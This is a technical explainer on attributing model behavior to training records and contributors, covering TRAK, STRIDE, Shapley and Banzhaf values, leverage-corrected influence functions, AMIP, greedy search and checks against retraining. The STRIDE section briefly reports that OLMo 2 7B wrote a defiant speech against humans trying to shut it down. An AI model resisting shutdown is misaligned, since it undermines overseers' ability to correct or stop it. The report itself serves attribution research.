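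The original formula also divides the score by one minus the record's leverage. Park and colleagues dropped this division because it had little effect on their results. Omitting it is reasonable for ordinary records, whose leverage is close to zero. But the division would multiply the score of a record with a leverage of 0.9 by ten, and the purpose of an audit for outsized influence is to find such records.

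Park and colleagues compared TRAK with datamodels built from far fewer models than Ilyas and colleagues used. The times are for one A100 processor. In the QNLI task, a language model judges whether a passage answers a question.

| Task | TRAK | Datamodels |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 20 models, 20 minutes, LDS 0.27 | 5,000 models, 42 hours, LDS 0.20 |
| QNLI (text) | 10 models, 11 hours, LDS 0.42 | 20,000 models, 122 days, LDS 0.34 |
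| ImageNet (images) | 100 models, 2 days, LDS 0.19 | 30,000 models, 1 year, LDS 0.14 |

With more models, datamodels can overtake TRAK. The scores in the table are much lower than the earlier correlation of 0.99, but that correlation pooled all the test images, so it partly reflects differences in difficulty between images. The LDS avoids this by comparing subsets for one test example at a time.

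A fairly good LDS doesn't guarantee that a method picks out the right records. On CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between TRAK's scores and the datamodel coefficients was only 0.26 among records with a nonzero coefficient. Park and colleagues found stronger evidence for TRAK by removing texts from a training set. They fine-tuned a language model with 300 million parameters on short texts containing facts. When they removed the texts that TRAK ranked highest for certain facts and fine-tuned again, accuracy on those facts fell by 34%. Removing the texts labeled as stating the facts lowered it by only 12%. Chang and colleagues' finding that TRAK failed to find fact-stating sentences among millions therefore doesn't prove that it fails to find influential ones.

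### STRIDE

Even ten retrained models are too many for most pretraining runs. *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) keeps the regression but replaces the retrained models with simulated ones. It uses ideas from compressive sensing, a branch of signal processing with methods for recovering a long list of numbers from a few measurements when nearly all of them are zero. If $k$ of $n$ records matter to an answer, the number of subsets needed is on the order of $k\log(n/k)$. The largest setting had 11.4 million records. If about 50 of them matter, the formula gives 617, and Dagli and colleagues used 1,000 subsets.

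For each subset, the researchers train a "steering operator", a small add-on that reads the finished model's internal activations and shifts its output scores. The training rewards an operator for improving predictions on the subset's records and penalizes it for changing predictions on others. It also encourages the operators' effects to add up across records. To score a new query, they apply every operator, measure how much each changes the loss, and run a LASSO on the results.

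STRIDE was tested on the pretraining of four language models with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters. On the largest model, it took 9.9 hours on one processor. Its LDS was between 0.16 and 0.18, compared with 0.14 to 0.16 for the next-best method on the three models where that method could be run. A correlation of 0.17 is still much too weak to support an accusation against a contributor.

The design also has weaknesses for an audit. The operators learn from the subset's text, not from models retrained with or without it, so their effect is closer to that of extra training on the subset than to that of removing it. Because their training favors additive effects, they are poorly suited to showing that two contributors are redundant. Influence may not be concentrated in 50 records, since Grosse and colleagues found it widely spread. If 1% of the 11.4 million records mattered, the same formula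 would give about 525,000 subsets.

One published example suggests that shared words drive some of the scores. OLMo 2 7B wrote a defiant speech to complete a prompt about humans trying to shut it down, and STRIDE traced the speech to advice for federal contractors on government shutdowns.

### When contributors duplicate each other

Suppose there are three contributors, A, B and C, and a behavior appears if A's or B's records are in the training data. The behavior measure is 1 if it appears and 0 otherwise. If the auditor removes only A from the full dataset, B's records still produce the behavior, so A's leave-one-out effect is zero. B's effect is zero for the same reason, and C has no effect at all, so removing contributors one at a time would attribute the behavior to no one.

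Now suppose that the auditor trains a model on each of the eight possible subsets of contributors and fits a regression without a penalty. The behavior appears in all four subsets that include A, and in two of the four that don't. For A, the coefficient is

$$w_A = \frac{1+1+1+1}{4} - \frac{1+1+0+0}{4} = 0.5$$

B's coefficient is also 0.5. C's is zero, because the behavior appears in three of the four subsets with C and three of the four without.

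The regression identifies both A and B as sources. Its estimate of 0.5 for A is the average difference A makes across datasets from which B may be missing, and an auditor needs this number to find out where a behavior came from. To predict what would happen if A withdrew, the auditor needs A's realized influence on the model trained on everyone's data, which is zero.

The Shapley value is another such average. Lloyd Shapley devised it in the 1950s to divide the proceeds of cooperation fairly, and Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, applied it to training data. Imagine that the contributors join in random order, and that someone retrains the model each time. A contributor's Shapley value is the average change in the behavior measure when it joins. If $v(S)$ is the measure for a model trained on the contributors in $S$, and $N$ is the set of all $n$ contributors, then

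$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Shapley values are zero for a contributor that never changes anything, equal for interchangeable contributors, and add up to the difference between the model trained on everyone's data and an untrained one. In the example, A changes the result whenever it joins before B, which happens in half of all orders, so the Shapley values are again 0.5, 0.5 and 0.

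With more contributors, the two averages diverge. The regression gives every subset equal weight, and most subsets contain about half of the contributors. The Shapley value gives every subset *size* equal weight, so the few subsets that are nearly empty or nearly complete get much more weight. Suppose that any one of ten contributors is enough to produce the behavior. Each contributor then makes a difference only when the other nine are absent, which is one of the 512 possible subsets of those nine. Its regression coefficient is therefore about 0.002, and the ten coefficients add up to about 0.02. Its Shapley value is 0.1, and the ten values add up to 1. When many contributors supply similar data, an equally weighted regression can therefore miss a source's influence almost as completely as leave-one-out does.

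Weighting all subsets equally gives the Banzhaf value from game theory. *Data Banzhaf* (2022) shows that, within a broad family of averages over subsets, the Banzhaf value is the most robust to noise in the measured outcomes, including noise from training. A regression can also produce Shapley values. *An Efficient Framework for Crediting Data Contributors of Diffusion Models* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2024) does this by sampling very small and very large subsets more often and requiring the coefficients to add up to the total effect.

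Any single number per contributor still leaves out the interaction between contributors. In the example, the fitted regression is $0.25 + 0.5z_A + 0.5z_B$, which predicts 0.25 when both are absent and 1.25 when both are present. The true values are 0 and 1. *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) gives a way to estimate, without fitting the datamodel, how large such errors will be, so an auditor could check whether a linear datamodel is good enough.

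If it isn't, the auditor can fit the interactions. The exact formula for the example is $z_A + z_B - z_A z_B$, or equivalently $1 - (1-z_A)(1-z_B)$. With ten duplicate contributors, the first form grows to 1,023 terms, but the second remains a single product subtracted from 1. In *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026) build their regression from compact products of this kind. They tested it on 24 groups of training records that taught steps of a chained arithmetic task. Some groups taught the same step, and others were useful only together. With 512 retrained models, their regression predicted the results of training on new subsets better than linear and other standard datamodels did with 1,024. The gain was smaller on a more ordinary task, fine-tuning a model on facts, where the share of variance explained rose from 0.58 to 0.67.

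An auditor can answer both questions with a fitted formula of this kind. In the example, the formula predicts that removing A alone changes nothing and that removing A and B together eliminates the behavior.

### Records or contributors

An auditor can run the regression over single records or whole contributors, and the choice can determine whether the audit finds anything. Suppose one contributor supplies 1,000 records to a large dataset, and any 250 of them are enough to produce a behavior. A random half of the dataset's records will include about 500 of the 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 16. A count below 250 would be almost 16 standard deviations from the mean, so in practice every model the auditor trains will show the behavior. Because the output never varies, every record's coefficient is zero, and so is the sum of the contributor's 1,000 coefficients.

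If the auditor instead includes or leaves out all of the contributor's records together, the behavior appears in every model trained with them and in none trained without them, so the coefficient is 1, the full effect.

Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar problem with a photograph of a plane against a blue sky. If every subset contains plenty of such photographs, none of them seems to matter. They suggest using smaller subsets, which sometimes leave out most of a group. But in the example this works only near one size. A random tenth of the data contains about 100 of the contributor's records, so the behavior never appears and the coefficients are zero again. A random quarter contains about 250, and the behavior appears about half the time. Each record then gets a coefficient of about 0.03, the chance that exactly 249 of the others are present, so that adding it makes the behavior appear.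 An auditor would have to know the threshold in advance to choose this size. Even then, the 1,000 coefficients add up to about 29, although removing all the records would change the measure by only 1.

A standard LDS can't reveal the problem either. It usually relies on random halves of the records, and this contributor's behavior is present in all of them, so a method could score perfectly and still miss the contributor.

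An audit of contributors should use the contributor as the unit of the regression. This fails if someone supplies records under several names. Ghorbani and Zou valued each source as a unit when they studied medical records from 22 British health centers. For predicting colon cancer, the center in Nottingham had a clearly negative value, meaning its records tended to make predictions worse. Ghorbani and Zou suspect that age was the reason. Older patients were more likely to be diagnosed in the data as a whole, but not noticeably so in Nottingham.

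### The cost in retraining

There are usually far fewer contributors than records, which makes the regression much smaller, but an auditor still has to sample subsets because 24 contributors have 16.8 million of them. The 512 models that Heidari and colleagues trained on their 24 groups are a realistic number. If each model uses about half the data, together they take as much compute as 256 full training runs. That would be about 11 days on one machine for a fine-tune that takes an hour, or $256 million for a pretraining run that costs $1 million.

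Leaving out each of the 24 contributors in turn would take only 25 runs, and would be enough to detect the influence of the contributor with 1,000 records. But training is noisy, and a regression makes better use of repeated runs because every run provides information about every contributor. With $m$ runs on random halves, the standard error of a coefficient is about $2\sigma/\sqrt{m}$, where $\sigma$ is the variation between runs that the regression doesn't explain. With 512 runs, that is $0.09\sigma$. Dividing the same 512 runs between the full dataset and the 24 leave-one-out datasets gives each about 20 runs, and the standard error is about $0.32\sigma$ if the noise is the same.

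These precise estimates describe models trained on half the data, not the model under audit. Training on larger subsets produces models closer to the audited one, but each contributor is then absent from fewer subsets, so its effect is harder to measure.

Lin and colleagues reduce the computation each run needs. They remove the less important parameters from a trained image generator, fine-tune what remains on all the data to restore its quality, and then briefly fine-tune this smaller model on the data from each subset of contributors. Their proof that the error stays within a bound assumes a convex loss (one that curves upward everywhere) and unlimited fine-tuning. In practice the fine-tuning is short, and it starts from a model that has already learned from every contributor. If a behavior survives a short fine-tune without the data of the contributor it came from, the method will underestimate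 that contributor's effect.

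## From single records to a whole contributor

Few auditors have the resources to retrain a large model on hundreds of subsets. They usually have a score for each record instead, computed with an influence function or one of its shortcuts. The simplest way to estimate a contributor's influence is to add up the scores of its records.

If an auditor very slightly lowers the weight of all of a contributor's records, the behavior measure shifts by the sum of the shifts from lowering each record's weight alone. But an audit has to estimate the effect of removing the records entirely, and extrapolating that far can give a very inaccurate estimate.

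### Why the scores run low

Least squares fits a one-parameter model, $y = \theta x$, to five training records. Four have $x=1$ and $y=1$, and the fifth has $x=6$ and $y=0$. The best $\theta$ is $\sum xy / \sum x^2 = 4/40 = 0.1$. Without the fifth record it would be 1, so removing that record changes $\theta$ by 0.9. The influence function estimates this change by multiplying the record's $x$ by its prediction error and dividing by the curvature. This gives $6 \times 0.6 / 40 = 0.09$, a tenth of the true change.

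The error arises because the formula uses the curvature of the loss over all five records. That curvature is 40, and the fifth record supplies 36 of it. Removing the record leaves a curvature of only 4, so $\theta$ moves ten times as far as the formula predicts. The record's share of the curvature, $36/40 = 0.9$, is its leverage $h$. Dividing the score by $1-h$ corrects the error exactly: $0.09/0.1 = 0.9$.

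Statisticians have known this correction for linear regression since the 1970s. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, apply it to machine learning and add up the corrected scores over a group $S$:

$$B(\hat\theta_{-S}) - B(\hat\theta) \;\approx\; \sum_{i \in S} \frac{I_i}{1-h_i}$$

Here $I_i$ is the ordinary influence score of record $i$. The formula applies to generalized linear models, which include linear and logistic regression. In logistic regression, a record's leverage also depends on the model's predicted probability for it, and is very small when that probability is close to 0 or 1. Computing the leverages takes little extra work once the auditor has the inverse Hessian.

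In ordinary linear regression, the records' leverages add up to the number of parameters. A model with ten parameters and a million records therefore has an average leverage of 0.00001, and the correction matters only for rare outliers. When there are nearly as many parameters as records, the average leverage is close to 1, and almost every score is far too small.

### Groups in real data

Summed scores often rank groups well even when they are wrong about the size of the effect. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, trained logistic regressions on five datasets, including hospital records, emails and handwritten digits. For each dataset they built 1,700 groups containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training records. They made most groups from similar records so that removing a group would change the model a lot. They then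 retrained the model without each group in turn. The rank correlation between summed scores and actual effects was between 0.89 and 0.99. The sums usually underestimated the effects, often by a wide margin. The main exception was groups whose removal improved the model's test loss, where the sums were not consistently too small.

Two further tests used groups that arose naturally. In one, the contributors were paid workers who had written example sentences for a language task. The rank correlation with retraining was between 0.77 and 0.86, depending on the genre of the text, and the number of examples that a worker had written did not predict the worker's influence. In the other, the groups came from simple rules that label medical text automatically. There a rule's influence did follow the number of records it had labeled, but not how often its labels were right. Share of the data was thus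 a fair guide to influence in one dataset and useless in the other. (The language model in the first test was crude, with an accuracy of 50% on a three-way choice.)

Koh and colleagues also proved that the good ranking isn't guaranteed, by constructing data in which summed scores had the wrong sign for some groups. They left open why the ranking was so much better on real data. Rubinstein and Hopkins offer an explanation. If all records have similar leverage, dividing by $1-h$ scales up every score by about the same factor, so the uncorrected scores are too small but in the right order. The order breaks down when some groups have much higher leverage than others, and those are the groups an audit for outsized influence is meant to catch.

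Their experiments used logistic regression on six datasets. Except for the emails, the features came from neural networks that others had already trained.

| Dataset | Task | Training records | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESC-50 | Natural or artificial sound | 1,600 | 512 |
| CatDog | Cat or dog | 9,600 | 2,048 |
| AutoTruck | Car or truck | 9,600 | 2,048 |
| DogFish | Dog or fish | 1,800 | 2,048 |
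| Enron | Spam or ordinary email | 4,137 | 3,294 |
| IMDB | Positive or negative film review | 40,000 | 512 |

On the first five datasets, Rubinstein and Hopkins removed between 0.1% and 5% of the records, choosing them at random, by similarity or by high score, and retrained each time. The corrected sums were close to the actual effects in nearly every case, with some misses on ESC-50. The ordinary sums were usually too low, and on CatDog put the groups in the wrong order. They used the film reviews to test the effect of dataset size. The two methods agreed when there were many more reviews than features, but the ordinary scores got worse as the number of reviews fell.

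This is strong evidence for regression on fixed features, but it provides little evidence about language models whose layers all change during training, because none of the experiments involved training one.

### When a contributor repeats itself

Correcting each record's score does not ensure that the scores add up to the contributor's effect. In the earlier model $y=\theta x$, if a contributor supplies the outlier twice, the best $\theta$ is $4/76$, or about 0.053. Removing one copy raises it to 0.1, a change of 0.047. Removing both raises it to 1, a change of 0.947. Each copy has a leverage of $36/76$, about 0.47, and its corrected score exactly matches the 0.047 change from removing it alone. The two scores sum to about 0.095, a tenth of the contributor's actual effect.

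When only one copy is removed, the other keeps $\theta$ nearly unchanged, so neither looks important alone. When the contributor sent the record a second time, the size of its realized influence rose slightly, from 0.9 to 0.947, but the sum of its corrected scores fell from 0.9 to 0.095. An auditor who relied on the sum would conclude that the contributor had become much less influential.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, give the general rule for linear regression. If there are $c$ copies of a record, each with leverage $h$, then

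$$\frac{\text{effect of removing all } c}{\text{effect of removing one}} = \frac{c\,(1-h)}{1-ch}$$

In the example the ratio is 20, whereas simple addition would give 2. The ratio has no upper limit, because the denominator approaches zero as the copies' share of the curvature in their direction approaches 100%. Near-copies behave similarly. The effects of different records can also cancel out, so removing two records sometimes changes the result less than removing one. In that case, adding their individual effects overestimates their combined effect.

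Rubinstein and Hopkins prove a bound on the error of their corrected sums, and its conditions show why duplicates fall outside it. The bound compares the sum with a Newton step, which takes the finished model and jumps to the minimum of a quadratic approximation to the loss on the remaining records. For $k$ removed records, the two estimates of the change in $B$, to first order, differ by at most

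$$k^2\,\eta\,(1+2C_R)\,(\varepsilon + C_R C_\ell\,\delta), \qquad \text{provided } k \le \frac{1}{2\delta C_R}$$

The loss on every record must be convex. The constant $C_R$ grows as the largest leverage approaches 1, $C_\ell$ limits the size of any record's gradient, and $\eta$ limits how much the behavior measure depends on what any one record constrains. The overlap between different records, measured by $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$, must be small. For random data with $n$ records and $d$ features, the corrected sum is a good approximation as long as $k$ is well below about $n/\sqrt{d}$. In the duplicate example, $\delta$ is 0.47 and $C_R$ is 1.9, so the theorem covers groups of up to 0.56 records, which excludes even a single record. Records from one contributor tend to resemble each other, so the overlap condition may often be hard to meet for real contributors.

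### Scoring the contributor as a unit

An auditor who knows which records belong together can avoid the problem by taking a single Newton step for the whole contributor. Let $g_S$ be the sum of the gradients of its records, $H$ the Hessian of the total loss, and $H_S$ the part of $H$ that those records supply. Then

$$B(\hat\theta_{-S}) - B(\hat\theta) \;\approx\; \nabla B^\top (H - H_S)^{-1} g_S$$

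Unlike an ordinary influence function, this step leaves the contributor's own records out of the curvature. In the example, $g_S$ is 3.79 and the remaining curvature is 4, which gives 0.947, the exact answer. On most of their datasets, Koh and colleagues found that this step came very close to the result of retraining. It needs a new matrix inversion for each contributor, which is feasible for a few dozen contributors and a few thousand parameters but not for a language model. If the two copies are submitted under different names, each name still gets a score of only 0.047.

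For neural networks, researchers have looked for cheaper ways to account for interactions. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, keep the ordinary sum and add a term for the curvature of the behavior measure:

$$\frac{1}{n}\nabla B^\top u_S + \frac{1}{2n^2}\,u_S^\top H_B\, u_S$$

Here $u_S$ is the inverse Hessian (this time of the average loss) times the contributor's summed gradients, and $H_B$ is the Hessian of the behavior measure. The added term amounts to a sum over pairs of records, and a pair counts for more when both records push the measure in the same direction. The tests used groups of very similar records, models ranging from logistic regression to ResNet-9 (a small image network), and average test loss as the measure. The rank correlation between plain sums and retraining was high on handwritten digits but near zero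 in the harder settings. The added term raised it by up to 0.67. Summed TRAK and TracIn scores did about as well as the plain sums.

Part of the reason may be the choice of measure. A trained model is usually near the minimum of its average loss, where the gradient is close to zero, so a first-order score based on that loss provides little information. Hu and colleagues point out that if the measure is the training loss itself, every record in a linear regression scores exactly zero. An auditor should learn more from a measure of one specific behavior.

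The extra term doesn't help with the duplicate example, though. The measure there is $\theta$ itself, which has no curvature, so the term is zero and the estimate remains the plain sum of about 0.05. The error in that example comes from the curvature of the training loss. An older method by Samyadeep Basu and colleagues corrects for this curvature to second order, but here it would raise the estimate only to 0.097, and Heo and colleagues found it unstable on neural networks.

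The largest model in these experiments was Llama 3.1 8B, which the researchers used to test choosing data rather than removing it. For each of seven tasks, they fine-tuned the model on the 5% of about 270,000 examples that they expected to help most. Picking the examples with the highest individual scores gave an average result of 57.3, worse than the 63.0 from picking at random. Accounting for interactions between examples gave 66.9. The top-scoring examples were probably so similar that each added little once the model had seen the others.

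### The most influential set

So far the auditor has known which records to group. Often, though, the auditor wants to know whether any small group of records, whoever supplied them, could have produced this behavior. The most influential set is the group of a given size whose removal would change the result most. Finding it by testing every group is impractical. A dataset of 400 records has more than a billion groups of four, and at one second per refit, checking them would take over 33 years.

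In *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) proposed a fast approximation for economics, the approximate maximum influence perturbation (AMIP).

1. Fit the model once and compute the influence score of every record.
2. Sort the records by score, in the direction that would overturn the result.
3. Take the top records, up to a chosen share of the data such as 1%, and add up their scores to predict the change.
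4. Refit the model once without those records to see the actual change.

One of their examples is a trial in Mexico that offered small loans to poor households. Across about 16,500 households, access to loans appeared to lower business profits by 4.55 dollars every two weeks, with a standard error of 5.88. One household had a score of 4.95, enough to reverse the sign, and refitting without it gave the predicted gain of 0.40 dollars. Removing 15 households gave a gain of 7.03 dollars with a standard error of 2.55, a statistically significant result in the opposite direction.

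The refit in the last step replaces an estimate with a proven lower bound. The most influential set of that size must change the result by at least as much as the refit shows. Refitting also helps when the scores are too small. In the duplicate example, AMIP would predict a change of only 0.05, but it would pick the right two records, and refitting would show the full 0.947.

Other researchers later applied AMIP to gene-expression data and to votes comparing chatbot answers. *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* (2023) notes that the approximation is most accurate when few data points are removed, because it extrapolates from the full data. In a simulated regression by Broderick and colleagues, the approximation was very good when less than 2.5% of the data was removed.

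Broderick and colleagues show that removing the worst 1% of records can overturn a result even when the data are clean and the model is correct, so an influential set is not evidence of wrongdoing. The predicted change (the AMIP) equals $\hat\sigma\,T$, where $\hat\sigma$ measures how widely the influence scores vary and $T$ depends mainly on the share removed. For a share of 1% and scores that follow a bell curve, $T$ is about 0.027. The AMIP does not shrink as the number of records $N$ grows, whereas the ordinary standard error, $\hat\sigma/\sqrt{N}$, does. With a million records, removing the worst 1% would therefore move the result by about 27 standard errors. An auditor who found such a set in a model's training data would know that the behavior is sensitive to removing a small share of the records, but would still have to check whether those records came disproportionately from one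 contributor.

### How the search fails

AMIP can also miss an influential set of records, and refitting doesn't always expose the mistake. Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, looked for such failures in linear regression. In their simplest case, 1,000 points follow a downward slope of about −1, and one more point lies a million units away on both axes. That point pulls the fitted slope to nearly +1. The line passes almost exactly through it, so its prediction error, and therefore its influence score, is close to zero. AMIP chose an ordinary point, and refitting without that point changed almost nothing. Scoring each record by the exact effect of removing it, as the leverage correction does in linear regression, solved this case.

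It did not solve the next one, where ten outliers sat together. They turned a slope of −0.99 into one of 0.52, but each made the others look unimportant, which statisticians call masking. Both AMIP and the sum of exact single-record effects picked a mixture of outliers and ordinary points, and refitting without those points did not reverse the slope. Huang and colleagues proved that as two outliers move farther away together, the sum of their individual effects approaches zero, while the effect of removing both approaches a fixed value that is generally not zero.

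The same thing happened in real data. In a study of 65,539 mouse cells, removing 172 of them reversed the estimated relationship between the activity of two genes. AMIP and the exact-effect method could each remove up to 656 cells, but neither found a set that reversed the relationship. In a set of 340 house sales, both methods missed three houses whose removal reversed the relationship between pool size and price.

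A greedy search found the right records every time. It removes the single most influential record, refits the model, rescores the remaining records, and repeats. In the duplicate example, removing one copy would raise the other's corrected score from 0.047 to 0.9, so the search would find it at the next step. For a regression with 75,000 records and 50 features, the greedy search took about 75 seconds, compared with 0.03 seconds for AMIP. Hu and colleagues got better results from greedy search than from one-pass selection at every set size they tried, including on a small neural network. A large model would have to be retrained after every removal, so finding a group of 250 records would take 250 training runs.

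Greedy search can fail too. If the most influential single record doesn't belong to the most influential set, the search picks the wrong record first and cannot undo the choice. Huang and colleagues found no realistic data in which this error hid a reversal, but Ankur Moitra and Dhruv Rohatgi had already constructed artificial data on which the search fails. A contributor who knew the method might be able to construct such data too.

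### Clearing a contributor

These searches can show that a small set of records matters, but failing to find such a set doesn't prove that none exists. To clear a contributor with 250 records, an auditor would need proof that no set of 250 records could have produced the behavior. Lower-bound algorithms supply this kind of proof. They compute a threshold such that removing any smaller set of records can't reverse the result. Huang and colleagues left them out of their comparison because these algorithms don't identify a most influential set.

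Moitra and Rohatgi, Daniel Freund and Hopkins, and later Rubinstein and Hopkins developed such algorithms for linear regression, where the result in question is the sign of one coefficient. No comparable algorithm covers neural networks, and even for linear regression, Hu and colleagues describe the earlier algorithms' guarantees as limited to very special cases, such as data with only a few features or with features that are all zeros and ones.

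Most of the other guarantees are nearly as narrow. The leverage correction for one record and the Newton step for a whole contributor are exact only when the loss is quadratic, as in linear regression. For logistic regression, Koh and colleagues bound the gap between the Newton step and retraining, but the bound is tight only if the loss curves strongly in every direction or training penalizes large parameters heavily. The error bounds for AMIP require that only a small share of the data is removed and that the model is smooth and has a well-defined solution, which neural networks usually lack.

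Only the guarantee for refitting carries over, because removing a set of records and retraining shows what that set did in any kind of model. The auditor still has to average over several training runs; Hu and colleagues used five for their small network.

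## Checks against retrained models

Attribution methods estimate what a retrained model would do, so they can be tested by retraining the model and comparing the results with the estimates. Koh and Liang's early estimates matched retraining well on a very small image network, but in later comparisons on larger networks the match has mostly been worse.

### Deeper networks

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) began with a network that identifies species of iris from a few measurements. It was small enough for them to compute the exact Hessian, so a poor result couldn't be blamed on approximating it. They took the test flower that the network predicted worst, selected the one-sixth of training records with the highest estimated influence on it, and retrained the network with each of those records removed in turn. The rank correlation between the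 estimated effects and those measured by retraining was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it. Widening the network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56.

On handwritten digits, the correlation fell from 0.87 in a network with 2,600 parameters to 0.22 in ResNet-50, a standard deep image network. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, it fell from 0.69 in the smallest network tried to 0.36 in ResNet-50. These figures are for the worst-predicted test image. For a typical photograph, the correlation in ResNet-50 was only 0.09. Weight decay didn't reliably raise the correlation in the larger networks. On the photographs, ResNet-18 had a correlation of 0.42 with weight decay and 0.69 without it.

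In the smallest digit network, the estimates ranked the highest-scoring training records well but ranked low-scoring records much less accurately. This weakness is tolerable in an audit meant to find only large effects.

The worst result came from ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million photographs, where the correlations for two test images were below 0.15. Basu and colleagues doubted the retraining as much as the estimates, because the loss on one of the test images fell by 0.68 when they trained the finished model for two more passes over the data with nothing removed. The effect of any single photograph is probably too small to detect against a change of that size.

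### The question that influence functions answer

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the gap between influence estimates and retraining into five parts:

1. Retraining starts from the original untrained parameters, while an influence function describes changes near the finished ones.
2. Damping holds the estimate close to the finished parameters.
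3. Developers stop training early, so a retrained model also differs because it has trained for longer.
4. The formula replaces a curved response with a straight line.
5. Software only approximates the product with the inverse Hessian.

The first three parts accounted for most of the gap in every neural network they tried. In logistic regression, all five were small.

The measured effect of removing a contributor can depend heavily on where retraining starts. In a small example, a model predicts $y = ax_1 + bx_2$, and training starts from $a=b=0$. One contributor supplies a single record with $x=(1,0)$ and $y=1$, and another supplies one with $x=(0,1)$ and $y=1$. Training fits both exactly, at $a=b=1$. Retraining from $a=b=0$ without the second contributor would leave $b$ at 0, so that contributor determined $b$ completely. But continuing from the finished model without the second record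 changes nothing, because the model already fits the first one. The influence function also gives zero, because the gradient of a perfectly fitted record is zero. The leverage correction is undefined here, since the record's leverage is 1 and the correction divides zero by zero. Language models seldom fit a record perfectly, but a record they have memorized has a small gradient, so the only contributor covering a subject could get a low score.

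What the estimates do approximate is the finished model after an adjustment to fit one record worse. Bae and colleagues call this the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), the solution to

$$\arg\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i D_i(\theta,\hat\theta) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}L(z,\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\hat\theta\|^2$$

The $D_i$ terms penalize changes to the model's outputs, and the last term penalizes changes to its parameters. The table gives the rank correlation of influence estimates with three versions of the true effect, for networks trained on handwritten digits.

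| Network | Retraining from the original start | Retraining from the finished model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network with two hidden layers | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate a different quantity, the PBRF, which is good enough for tasks such as finding mislabeled records. But realized influence corresponds to the column for retraining from the original start, where the correlations are close to zero.

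That column is weaker evidence against influence functions than it looks. Each correlation is calculated from only 20 records, so two unrelated lists would often show a correlation of 0.2 or -0.2. The researchers also chose the records at random, and removing one ordinary digit from thousands should change the model very little. The retrained models may have differed mainly by chance.

### Noise between training runs

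Suppose that a behavior measure varies with standard deviation $\sigma$ between runs on identical data. An auditor trains $m$ models with a record and $m$ without it. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/m}$, so an effect of size $d$ is twice its standard error only if

$$m \ge \frac{8\sigma^2}{d^2}$$

The 250 top-ranked tasks that Bouadi and colleagues removed had an average effect of about 0.000052 each. If their standard deviation of 0.004 represents the noise between runs, detecting one such task would take about 47,000 runs with it and as many without. Detecting all 250 together would take one run with them and one without. When a contributor's records have similar effects that add up, the number of runs needed to detect them together falls with the square of the number of records. Basu and colleagues likewise suggest testing groups of records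 instead of single ones.

Noise also limits the correlation that any method can achieve. If the true effects of different records have standard deviation $\tau$, and each measured effect carries noise with standard deviation $s$, even a perfect method's expected correlation with the measurements is only about $\tau/\sqrt{\tau^2+s^2}$. With noise ten times as large as the effects, that is 0.1. A correlation near zero can therefore result from either a bad method or a noisy test. Noise affects the LDS less because its subsets differ by a large share of the data.

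Replaying a logged training run with the record left out avoids most of the noise, but the result describes only that run, not what the training procedure would usually produce.

### Differentiating through the training run

Unrolling methods estimate the result of such a replay. Suppose that record $z$ entered training at step $s$ of $T$. With plain gradient descent, leaving it out of that step changes the behavior measure by about

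$$\eta_s\,\nabla B(\theta_T)^\top \Big[\prod_{t=s+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_t H_t)\Big]\nabla L(z,\theta_s)$$

The product in brackets accounts for how later steps alter the change. In a direction with curvature $h$, each step multiplies the change by $1-\eta h$. If $\eta h$ is 0.01, only 0.004% of the change remains after a thousand steps, because training on the other records moves the parameters back. If $\eta h$ is 0.00001, 99% remains. TracIn omits this product, so it counts both changes in full.

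If a record enters at every step of a run of $K$ steps and the curvature stays constant, its contributions in that direction add up to

$$\eta\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}(1-\eta h)^k = \frac{1-(1-\eta h)^K}{h}$$

For a very long run, this is $1/h$, the inverse curvature in the influence function. For a short run in a flat direction, it is only about $\eta K$, because the parameters haven't had time to move far.

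SOURCE, which Juhan Bae and colleagues published in 2024, uses this idea. It divides training into a few segments and treats the curvature as constant within each one. The auditor needs checkpoints and a separate set of curvature factors for each segment, so SOURCE takes a small multiple of EK-FAC's compute. Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom published MAGIC in 2025 and describe it as near-optimal. It applies the chain rule backward through every step of the full, unsimplified training run to get the exact derivative of the behavior measure with respect to each record's weight. Using that derivative to predict the effect of removing a record is still an approximation, and each new behavior measure needs another backward pass through training. Sindlinger and colleagues left both methods out of their experiments because they scale poorly to many queries.

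Deng and colleagues corrected such estimates to account for the optimizer and measured the error that remained. Most of it comes from the straight-line approximation, and it grows with the size of the training steps. For a small digit network, the corrected estimates had a rank correlation with true replays of 0.21 at a learning rate of 0.001 and 0.95 at 0.000001. The 0.95 is less impressive than it seems, because the run had only 78 steps and each parameter could move by only about 0.0001 in total. On Llama 3.2 1B, lowering the learning rate raised the correlation from 0.28 to 0.67.

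Error also accumulates as training continues after the step that uses a record. In the digit networks, the estimates were nearly perfect for records used just before the end of training and worst for those used at the start, which is a bad sign for audits of long pretraining runs. Deng and colleagues found that they could identify which scores to distrust with a formula that needs no retraining. It predicted the size of each record's error with a rank correlation between 0.83 and 0.89, though they checked it only on the digit networks.

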